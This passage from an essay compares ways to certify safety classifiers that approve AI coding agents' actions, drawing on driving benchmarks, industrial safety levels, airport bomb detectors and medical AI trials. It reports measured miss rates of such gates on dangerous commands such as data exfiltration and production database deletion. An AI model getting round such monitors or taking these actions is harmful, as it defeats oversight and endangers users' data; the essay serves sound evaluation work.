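| Typical braking time compared with the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes in the 38 cases | 3 | 0 |

The real drivers had no crashes because the researchers selected only near-crashes, so when they braked is better evidence. Olleja and colleagues believe these people drove about as safely as average or somewhat worse, so a careful driver shouldn't brake later than they did. The regulation's two simulated drivers represent the same ideal person, but they seem to err in opposite directions. The first crashed when the other car moved across quickly, because its reaction time is the same however urgent the danger. The second may be too cautious, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

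Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built its own reference driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes an always attentive driver who "simply does not exist in the human population". NIEON's reaction time depends on the situation. Waymo's researchers estimate how long a situation takes to go from the first surprising sign to clear danger, and the shorter that time, the sooner NIEON responds. They fitted this relationship to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road, and took the limits on braking and swerving largely from real crashes and near-crashes.

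Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared NIEON with Waymo's software in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, using 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, although the software also had the lower risk of serious injury in every case. NIEON entered each conflict at the position and speed that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison tests only the emergency response, not whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier.

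Waymo's pass rule is stricter than an overall average. The software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar scenarios (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 2022). Good results with cars turning left therefore can't make up for bad ones with pedestrians. Waymo also gives NIEON a faster response when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, which raises the standard where a collision would do the most harm, but Waymo chooses these settings itself.

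Developers can test a product against a simulated expert before release, whereas comparing the product with average drivers on the road takes far longer. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes, a result based on more than 220 million miles of driving.

### What Article 14 assumes about overseers

The EU's AI Act also relies on an attentive person. Once its duties for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 will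 require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This describes someone close to the attentive expert, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since Skitka's students overlooked just as many unannounced problems after learning about it. The UN's rules on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, warn that the better a system is, the more drivers trust it and the less closely they supervise it.

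Most coding agents probably fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, but a gate that releases medical results is more likely to be covered. Where Article 14 applies, someone would still need to be able to oversee the gate even if it beat a human baseline.

### A reviewer who reads hundreds of prompts

An obvious objection to the expert baseline is that nobody reviews prompts this attentively. Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day. At two minutes each, 200 prompts would take six hours and forty minutes. A certifier who rejects a gate because it performs worse than someone who reads every prompt may be comparing it with a reviewer no organisation employs.

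Waymo would reply that an imaginary driver is still a useful standard if evaluators can work out what that driver would do. A certifier could likewise have real experts judge a few hundred requests slowly, then build a simulated expert that judges new ones as they would. The simulated expert might be a detailed checklist, or an AI reviewer too slow and expensive for everyday use. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly proposes replacing rule-based reference drivers with a model learned from large amounts of human driving.

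The UN's simulated drivers show how using a simulated expert as the baseline can go wrong. Before a simulated expert sets the pass mark, the certifier should compare the simulation's decisions with those of real experts on difficult requests that the simulation hasn't seen. The simulation should also be built on a different AI model from the gate, or the two may miss the same dangers.

Experts also disagree, sometimes because their circumstances differ. The trade association techUK points out that "careful and competent" driving may mean different things in different jurisdictions, and doubts that any single metric would work for all automated vehicles. Similarly, an engineer at a start-up may accept a force-push that a bank would forbid. Giving the experts one organisation's written policy would remove some of this disagreement, but not all of it. If two experts still disagree on 10% of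 requests, the gate can match only one of them on each of those requests. Its average agreement with the two therefore can't exceed 95%, so it could never meet a 98% requirement.

### The cost of waiting, and severe actions

Waiting for an expert-level gate can also do more harm than good. In Anthropic's tester study, today's gate misses 11% of dangerous commands. At the study's rates, waiting six months for a gate that misses only 5%, instead of using today's, lets through about 75 more of every 100 dangerous commands during the wait. The better gate then stops only 6 more of every 100 than today's would. If the number of dangerous commands stays constant, it would take more than six years to make up for the delay.

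If people who already read carefully miss 5% today, they lose nothing by waiting for a better gate, and moving them to the current one would more than double their misses. An organisation could therefore require the expert standard only where careful review already happens, or where a single miss would do serious harm.

Reserving the expert for irreversible actions is the best answer to the objections about workload and delay. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day needs an expert for about eight of them, or 40 minutes of work at five minutes each. With so few requests, the organisation can use a real expert and keep them until a gate performs better. Auto mode already leaves some dangerous actions to a person. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who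 wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

An organisation still needs a way to identify severe actions, and any it misses will go through only the ordinary gate, which may miss the danger for the same reason. Sending a request to a person doesn't guarantee careful review either. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had escalated to them. An organisation that relies on an expert for severe actions should therefore plant test requests among the real ones to check that the expert is still reading them.

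## Using a fixed floor as the baseline

Both human baselines depend on finding suitable people and measuring them well. With a fixed floor, the certifier sets a number and tests only the gate.

A certifier needs a low floor to show that the gate has any skill, and a higher one to limit how many dangerous actions run.

### Better than blocking at random

A gate that blocks a share b of all requests at random also catches about a share b of the dangerous ones. The no-skill check therefore gives a gate credit only for what it catches beyond its false-block rate. These invented gates each judged 10,000 requests:

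| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 4,000 | 228 |
| Dangerous requests blocked (of 100) | 42 | 30 |
| Safe requests blocked (of 9,900) | 3,958 | 198 |
| Dangerous requests that random blocking would catch | 40 | 2 |
| Catch rate minus false-block rate | 2 points | 28 points |

Gate A catches more dangerous requests than Gate B, but only Gate B clearly does better than chance. Gate A blocked 4,000 requests, and blocking that many at random would have caught about 40 dangerous ones. The two more that Gate A caught could easily be luck.

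The share of all requests blocked is a weighted average of the two rates:

b = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate

A catch rate above the false-block rate is therefore also above b, so both comparisons lead to the same verdict. The lead over the false-block rate is better to report because b changes with the mix of requests. Suppose a gate blocks 80% of dangerous requests and 20% of safe ones. Its lead over b is 30 points if half the requests are dangerous and 59 points if 1% are, but its lead over the false-block rate is 60 points in both cases.

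A regulator may want to see how the two rates trade off, as well as a single pair of values. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made this point about airport explosive detectors.

The certifier should run the check separately for each kind of danger. Many dangerous commands delete things, so a gate that blocks every command containing the word "delete" could pass overall while doing no better than chance at stopping commands that leak passwords.

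Passing proves little more than that the gate does better than chance. A gate that blocks 3% of dangerous requests and 1% of safe ones passes, even though it lets 97% of dangerous requests through.

### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

The higher floor starts from the number of harmful actions that an organisation is willing to accept:

expected harmful actions = number of actions × base rate × miss rate

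"Harmful" here means that a dangerous action runs, whether or not it does damage. In the following invented example, a gate misses half the share of dangerous actions that people miss, but agents take three times as many actions because they no longer wait for approval.

| Per week | People approve | Gate approves |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Base rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous actions | 50 | 150 |
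| Miss rate | 60% | 30% |
| Harmful actions that run | 30 | 45 |

The gate beats the human baseline, yet harm rises by half. To keep harm at 30 actions a week, the gate could miss no more than 20%, a third of the human rate. If the organisation will accept only 15 a week, the limit is 15 divided by 150, or 10%. If the agents' work doubles again, the limit falls to 5%. A certificate based on this floor should therefore state the volume it covers.

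One could defend the gate by arguing that the extra 20,000 actions are useful work and that harm per action has halved. That argument is fair if each action puts something different at risk, but poor if every agent can reach the same production database, because the company can lose that database however much work it got done beforehand. Neither measure is the only correct one, so the certifier has to choose between them openly.

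 Aviation regulators chose the rate, and set their limits per flight hour.

### The same calculation in industrial safety

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies this reasoning to safety functions, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a target failure rate. Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the targets take two forms.

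| Level | Share of failures, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures, if needed more often or constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The columns match if you round a year to 10,000 hours. A valve that is needed once a year and fails 10% of the time will fail about once in ten years, or once in 100,000 hours.

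To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without the valve, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The valve can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2%, which is level 2.

Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, which is just outside level 1 in the first column. But a gate that receives dangerous requests every day falls under the second column, which starts at one failure per 100,000 hours. The gate in the invented example lets a dangerous request through about every four hours. This gap shows why a low miss rate is weak reassurance when dangerous requests are frequent. It doesn't mean that coding agents need the same targets, because most missed commands do far less damage than a burst tank.

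Redmill also warns against treating the levels as measured results. Software fails because of design mistakes, and testing can't confirm very low failure rates in any practical time. The levels therefore mostly determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, and rigorous development doesn't prove that the system meets its target. A certifier can measure a miss rate of 5% or 10%, but should be sceptical of a vendor who promises one in 100,000.

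### Stricter floors for worse harm

The formula counts a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database as one harmful action each. Aircraft regulators avoid this problem by sorting failures by severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, allows a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a hazardous failure, which may kill a few people, about once in 10 million hours, and a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft, about once in a billion hours.

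A certifier can do the same for a gate. The earlier example had 150 dangerous requests a week, and the table divides a year of those requests into three invented classes.

| Class | Example | Dangerous requests a year | Tolerable misses a year | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Deleting work that a colleague can restore | 7,000 | 2,100 | 30% |
| Serious | Uploading an engineer's access token to a shared internal cluster | 750 | 30 | 4% |
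| Severe | Deleting rows from a production database | 50 | 0.1 (one in ten years) | 0.2% |

A single floor for all three classes would be about 27%, and a gate could meet it while missing every severe request, because they make up less than 1% of the total.

Tests are unlikely to show that any current gate misses as few as 0.2% of severe requests. If the gate misses 10% of them, the organisation can still reach its target by keeping production passwords away from the agents, so that they make one severe request a year instead of 50. Or it can add a safeguard that stops 98% of what the gate misses. Redmill describes a British defence standard that limits how much credit a single safeguard can receive, however reliable its designers believe it is, so a second one can be necessary.

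Multiplying the two miss rates works only if the safeguards fail independently. That is hard to argue if both use the same AI model.

### Actions that the gate always denies

An organisation may decide that no user request should be enough to authorise certain actions. Anthropic calls rules against such actions "hard deny" rules, and the built-in one is auto mode's ban on sending data outside. "Soft deny" rules block destructive actions unless the user has specifically asked for them. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

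OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar division for Codex. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where policy allows, high-risk ones need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk ones. A user who explicitly overrides a denial may still be refused if the policy doesn't let users override that class.

There are two good reasons for rules that apply regardless of the user's consent. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March came from misjudging consent, which the gate doesn't have to assess under these rules. The harm may also fall on people who never consented, such as customers whose records leak. However, the gate will block some legitimate transfers.

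An absolute rule doesn't guarantee a miss rate of zero, because the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under it. An organisation also loses the built-in protection against data leaks if it writes its own hard-deny list without including Anthropic's defaults. The certifier should therefore test the configuration that people will use, and include requests in which the user plainly asks for the forbidden action.

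### How airports set a detection floor

In 1993, the FAA set minimum standards for machines that screen checked luggage for bombs. The FAA's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998) set a minimum detection rate for each category of explosive, an overall detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum speed of 450 bags an hour. Because each category had its own minimum, a machine that rarely detected one category could not pass by doing well on another. The FAA published the speed but kept the detection and false-alarm rates secret. Congress moved certification to the Transportation Security Administration in 2001.

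These figures applied only to the automated part of the system, which could not depend on "human skill, vigilance, or judgment" before the first alarm. An inattentive operator therefore can't lower the standard. However, an operator can still wrongly dismiss a certified machine's alarms.

The FAA set internal performance goals in 1983 and revised them in 1986, as the terrorist threat changed, and again in 1989. In 1991 it reviewed what was known about the amounts and types of explosive used in attacks on aircraft, which led to the 1993 standards. When it added detonators in 1998, it drew on designs collected from 38 manufacturers in 21 countries. This history explains what the machines had to find, but not why the FAA required one detection rate rather than a slightly higher one.

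### Arguments for and against a floor

The main advantage of a fixed floor is that careless approvers can't lower it. If people become less attentive, a gate that only has to match them can get worse too, whereas a 10% limit on misses stays at 10%. A vendor also can't make the test easier by giving people a confusing prompt. The number may still need to change, as the FAA's did, but someone has to decide to change it.

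Other people can also check later whether the gate meets a fixed floor. The National Academies' *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) describes how to do this kind of check with a second set of test bags. Evaluators run the bags through the machine when it is certified, then through the installed machine at the airport, and check whether the results agree. A certifier could keep a set of requests and rerun them whenever the gate's model changes, provided the developer never sees them.

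Unless the test set is also fixed, the same floor can be easy or hard to meet. Auto mode missed 17% of real dangerous actions in March and 11% of the testers' commands in the August study. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If the floor allowed a 10% miss rate, the gate would have failed on the first two sets and passed on the third only after it was strengthened, although part of the difference between sets comes from testing different versions of the gate.

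Critics can fairly call a fixed floor arbitrary. The aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours rests partly on a guess. Regulators started from accident records of about one serious accident per million flight hours, a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided the limit by 100. But a certifier who compares a gate with people also makes arbitrary choices, such as which people to test and how many dangers to show them. The assumptions behind a calculated floor are at least easy to see and dispute. How much harm to tolerate is still a value judgement, and the people who would suffer the harm should have more say than the vendor.

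Uncertain base rates are a more serious problem. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In the example with 30,000 actions a week and 15 tolerable misses, a base rate of 0.1% would allow a miss rate of 50%, while a base rate of 1% would allow only 5%. A comparison with people avoids this problem because the base rate cancels out if the gate and the people face the same mix of requests. The certifier can use the highest plausible base rate and relax the floor if later monitoring finds fewer dangerous actions, but that makes the next objection stronger.

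A strict floor can exclude a gate that would improve on what people do now. Airports faced this problem. The Flight Safety Foundation (1994) quoted a report that devices able to detect more sophisticated explosives were too slow or raised too many false alarms. In 1996 Congress added a temporary exception to certification, now in the U.S. Code. Until certified machines are commercially available, the government must help deploy uncertified ones that would significantly improve security. It must also require their replacement once certified ones go on sale.

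A certifier could likewise give a gate below the floor a temporary certificate if it clearly beats the typical approver and doesn't increase total harm. The certificate should expire on a fixed date. If it lasted until a better gate became available, a vendor with no competitors would have little reason to build one.

A floor can also be too lenient. If the limit is 25%, a gate that misses 20% passes, even if it replaces engineers who miss only 10%. Severity classes help because engineers are most likely to review carefully where mistakes are most serious, which is also where the floor is strictest. But a team may review minor changes carefully too. For that team, the certifier would have to measure the reviewers and require the gate to both meet the floor and match them.

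## How medicine has chosen the comparison

Regulators, hospitals and laboratories have already chosen baselines for software that takes over a clinician's check. Each choice requires a comparator, which is the person or process the software has to match or beat, and someone to supply the reference answer for every patient. Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is 100% minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

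### A fixed floor for eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. In April 2018, it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

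The evidence came largely from a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A certified photographer then photographed the same eyes with a different camera, covering more than twice the area, and scanned the retina in depth. Experienced readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded these better images without knowing the software's result. Three of them read each set of photographs, and the majority decided the grade.

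The reading centre's grades were the reference answers. The trial had no human comparator, so the software had to meet fixed minimums instead.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Goal | Value the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The measured sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 82%. The trial still succeeded because its statistical test only had to show that sensitivity was above 75%. A certifier who writes "at least 85%" into a pass rule should therefore state whether the measured rate or the whole confidence interval must meet that threshold.

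A human baseline might have set a much lower standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the figures don't show how well ophthalmologists would have done in this trial.

The reason for the 85% goal is less clear. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, explains the thresholds only as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The number of patients a company can recruit has nothing to do with how many missed cases are tolerable. A rival product the FDA cleared in 2022 had different thresholds, 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*.

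IDx-DR's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to both the software and the results until the data were final. A gate's developer could accept the same arrangement.

An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues think one reason is that experts had labelled the laboratory images from the same photographs that the software saw, so they couldn't count disease that the photographs didn't show. An approval gate's score would be inflated in the same way if the people labelling its test cases saw only what the gate sees. Auto mode's classifier, for example, doesn't see tool results, so labellers without those results would miss some of the dangers it misses.

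### What happened to IDx-DR afterwards

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software gave a result for only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) at a German diabetes hospital, compared with 96.1% in the trial. The hospital's staff didn't dilate patients' pupils or retake photographs that the software had rejected, both of which the trial allowed. Among patients who got a result, the software rated the disease milder than an ophthalmologist did in 4.8% of cases and more severe in 41.0%.

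The pass rule should specify how to count a missing result. According to the FDA's summary, clinics should immediately retest patients who get no result or refer them to a specialist. If the German hospital had referred them all, more than a third of its patients would have gone to a specialist without the software having found any disease. The software would have missed few patients with disease, but it would have saved much less work than the trial suggested.

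The FDA used a different comparator for later versions of IDx-DR. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, it judged that version in 2022 by its equivalence to an earlier one, using data from the original trial. Version 2.3 scored 87.7% for sensitivity and 90.1% for specificity, so little had changed. But if each version of a gate may be slightly worse than the last, several updates could take it below the original floor even if each one passes. A certifier who compares versions should also test each version against that floor.

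Authorisation didn't lead to widespread use. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an American analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports, however, that IDx-DR's maker accepts contractual liability for errors in place of the clinicians, which the paper calls exceptional.

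### Routine graders in England

England's national programme photographs diabetic patients' eyes, and people grade all the images. A primary grader looks at every patient's photographs. A second grader reviews the photographs of all patients in whom the first found disease, plus 10% of those the first found clear, and a third settles disagreements. Scotland has used rule-based software since 2011.

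Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, explain how the UK National Screening Committee would judge newer software. It should be compared with the programme's own graders under normal working conditions, since people may perform differently when they grade images for a study. The reference answer can be the final grade after all the human checks. Macdonald and colleagues also want to know how the software affects the whole programme, because graders who see its result may change their own grades.

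In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. They suggested holding the software to the minimum standard that the screening programme sets for its human graders, who must refer more than 85% of patients who need a referral and fewer than 20% of those who don't.

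Six of the eight systems exceeded 85% sensitivity on gradable images, but only one of those six also exceeded 80% specificity.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% |

NEC's software caught the most disease, but it also flagged 69.5% of the patients who didn't need a referral. These false alarms matter less than they would if the software referred patients by itself, because human graders would check the flagged images. But they do reduce the work the software saves.

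A floor taken from the rules for human staff is easier to defend than one chosen for the software alone. The programme already classes a grader who scores 85% or below as inadequate. An organisation with a similar rule for its approvers could set a gate's floor the same way, but few are likely to measure how well their approvers perform.

Rudnicka and colleagues also compared the software with the primary graders, but warned that this comparison favours the graders. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients have the disease, and the primary grader finds 900 and records the other 100 as clear. The second grader rechecks 10 of those 100 and finds disease in all 10. The final grades list 910 patients as having the disease, so the primary grader appears to have found 98.9% of cases, although the true figure is 90%. Software that flagged all 1,000 patients would appear to have raised 90 false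 alarms.

A company would flatter its approvers in the same way if it labelled every approved command as safe unless someone later reported damage.

In May 2026, the UK committee invited comments on new evidence that some systems are as effective as human graders, according to AOP's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026). It didn't recommend automated grading at that point. The consultation closed on 3 August, and the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) says the committee would review the responses before updating its recommendation.

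The FDA had authorised IDx-DR after a trial with 819 fully analysable patients, far fewer than in the London study. One possible explanation is that the software would replace part of a working programme in England, but would often fill a gap in the US. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many of them the alternative was no check at all.

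### Routine double reading in Sweden

European breast-screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need the second reader. The AI scored each one from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. A person still read every mammogram, with suspicious areas marked by the AI.

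*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or routine double reading without AI. Random assignment avoided the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison of real coding sessions, in which users chose their own mode.

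MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Because MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, it only had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
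| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening was 0.88 times the rate without AI (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI support passed. The trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. Sensitivity was higher with AI, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

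With AI support, radiologists also found 29% more cancers at screening and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A pass rule that tolerates slightly worse results makes most sense when the new method has benefits like these to offset them.

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of misses, since some tumours grow after the screening or don't show on the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If the same share applied in Sweden and the number of invisible cancers stayed constant, avoidable misses could rise by 64% before total interval cancers rose by 20%. MASAI's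 results were better than the 20% limit, but a certifier who counts incidents that no approver could have prevented would face the same problem.

Double reading, the human comparator, also missed many cancers. It found 73.8% of them in MASAI, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites similar rates of about 70% from Germany. Double reading was still the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt AI, because a screening service that didn't adopt AI would continue with it.

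The trial measured how radiologists and AI did together, not how the AI would do alone. Its results therefore include any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the AI hadn't marked them, as British readers did in a study by Taib and colleagues. The results also come from one version of the software. On Norwegian mammograms, a later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI, so it would send a different set of mammograms to a second reader.

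Gommers and colleagues concluded that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening. In January, AJMC (2026) quoted Gommers, the lead author, as saying the results potentially justified using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

### Misses in radiologists' own reports

Software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself would be closer to an approval gate, because no radiologist would routinely look at the images it cleared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes this for Britain, with clinicians able to request a radiologist's review. An estimated 330,000 X-rays there had been waiting more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the software's report would replace a radiologist's report that came after a long wait.

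The natural baseline is the radiologist's ordinary report, which also contains misses. Published estimates of the miss rate vary widely. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* cites a rate of 19% for early lung cancers that appear as small spots on the image. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* found important misses in only 0.1% of radiologists' reports.

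The low figure comes from using AI to search for the radiologists' errors. The software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their finished reports and found 5,289 apparent discrepancies. An outside radiologist, working for the software vendor's service, judged 47 to be clinically relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. Counting every discrepancy as a radiologist's miss would have given about 150 times the confirmed number.

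The 35 misses are also a minimum, because the software couldn't flag anything that it had missed too. The 0.1% is a share of all X-rays, whereas a miss rate is a share of the abnormal ones. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal images between 1% and 20%. The 35 misses would be 14% of the abnormal images at 1%, and 0.7% at 20%. The share at the hospitals in the study may have been above 20%.

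Researchers can compare the software's misses with the radiologists' only if both judge the same images and experts decide which findings were present. They should also sort the misses by severity, since software that missed fewer minor findings but more tumours would be worse for patients.

A certifier could use the same method on approval logs by running the gate on commands that people approved and asking experts to judge the ones it blocks. The experts should also review a random sample of the ones it allows. Otherwise the certifier will not find dangers that both the person and the gate missed.

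### Laboratory results and pharmacy work

Laboratories have released test results automatically for years, a practice called autoverification. Rules hold back any result that looks wrong, such as one outside set limits, and release the rest to the patient's record. The system in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* has 25,487 rules and issues about 80,000 reports a day without manual review. The College of American Pathologists and an international laboratory standard require laboratories to test such systems before use.

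In most published tests, staff and software judge the same results and the laboratory counts how often they agree. The staff are both the comparator and the source of the reference answers. But *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes manual review as subjective and dependent on experience, and *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* adds that reviewers get tired and make mistakes. If a tired reviewer releases a wrong result and the software holds it back, the laboratory counts the disagreement as the software's error.

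High agreement can also mean very little. If staff hold back 500 of 10,000 reports, software that releases everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

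Software that released everything would have a kappa of zero. A program that held back 400 of the 500 reports the staff held back, plus 100 others, would agree with the staff 98% of the time and have a kappa of 0.79. Kappa still gives a wrongly released result the same weight as a needlessly delayed one, so a certifier should report the two error rates as well.

Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* tell laboratories to set their criteria before testing, check every rule and release no patient results during the test. They also call for a predetermined percentage of automatically validated results. That target ensures the software saves work but doesn't limit errors, so a gate could meet it by approving dangerous commands. Checking every rule would work well for a gate's fixed allow and deny rules, but not for a classifier, which has no complete list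 of rules to check.

The same questions arise when another person takes over the work. On some hospital wards, pharmacy technicians now record which medicines a patient takes, a job that nurses or doctors used to do. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards* reviews 11 studies of this work. Several again compared technicians with the people who usually did the job, and found fewer discrepancies when technicians did it.

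One of the studies recorded 629 discrepancies in patients' medicines and 860 prescribing errors. Prescribers accepted and corrected 45% of the discrepancies and 96% of the errors. We can't tell how many of the rejected discrepancies were false alarms, because the prescribers may have been judging challenges to their own work.

Technicians can also take over the pharmacist's final check of dispensed medicines, but an accuracy requirement for this check could be misleading. Suppose a hospital required 99.5% of a technician's decisions to be correct, and one prescription in 200 contained an error. A technician who approved everything would meet the requirement. A better rule would require the technician to catch a minimum share of errors, and the hospital could measure that share by planting errors.

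### Keeping the comparator and the reference answer apart

Medicine has used routine practice, fixed floors and combinations of the two.

| Case | What the software had to match or beat | Who or what supplied the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR in the United States | Fixed floor | Expert reading centre |
| Eye screening in England | Routine graders, and the minimum set for them | Final grade after up to three human checks |
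| MASAI | Routine double reading | Cancers found at screening or later |
| Normal chest X-rays | Radiologists' ordinary reports | Other radiologists |
| Laboratory results | Laboratory staff | The same staff |

Experts often supply the reference answer because it has to be as close to the truth as possible. They should have better images and more time than any clinic could provide, since they only have to judge the test cases. The comparator should be an ordinary clinician working at their usual speed, because it has to represent what would happen without the software.

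Confusing these roles can reverse the conclusion about a gate. Suppose experts label 100 requests as dangerous. A typical approver blocks 40 of them, and a gate blocks 80, including 30 of the 40 that the approver blocked.

| How the certifier runs the comparison | Gate's catch rate | Rate to match |
|---|---|---|
| Experts label the requests, and the typical approver is the comparator | 80% | 40% |
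| The typical approver's decisions are also the labels | 75% | 100% |
| The experts who wrote the labels are also the comparator | 80% | 100% |

The gate catches twice as many dangerous requests as the approver, but it passes only in the first row. In the second row, 50 of its correct blocks also count as false blocks, because the approver allowed those requests. In the third row, the experts score 100% by definition, so holding a gate to an expert standard requires a second group of experts.

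None of these medical cases required the software to match an expert, but IDx-DR's sensitivity floor of 85% meant that it had to find at least 85% of the disease that the reading centre found. How demanding a fixed floor is for a gate likewise depends on who labels the test requests. If the labellers overlook subtle dangers, the gate isn't penalised for missing them, and 85% becomes easier to reach.

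### Where the comparison with medicine fails

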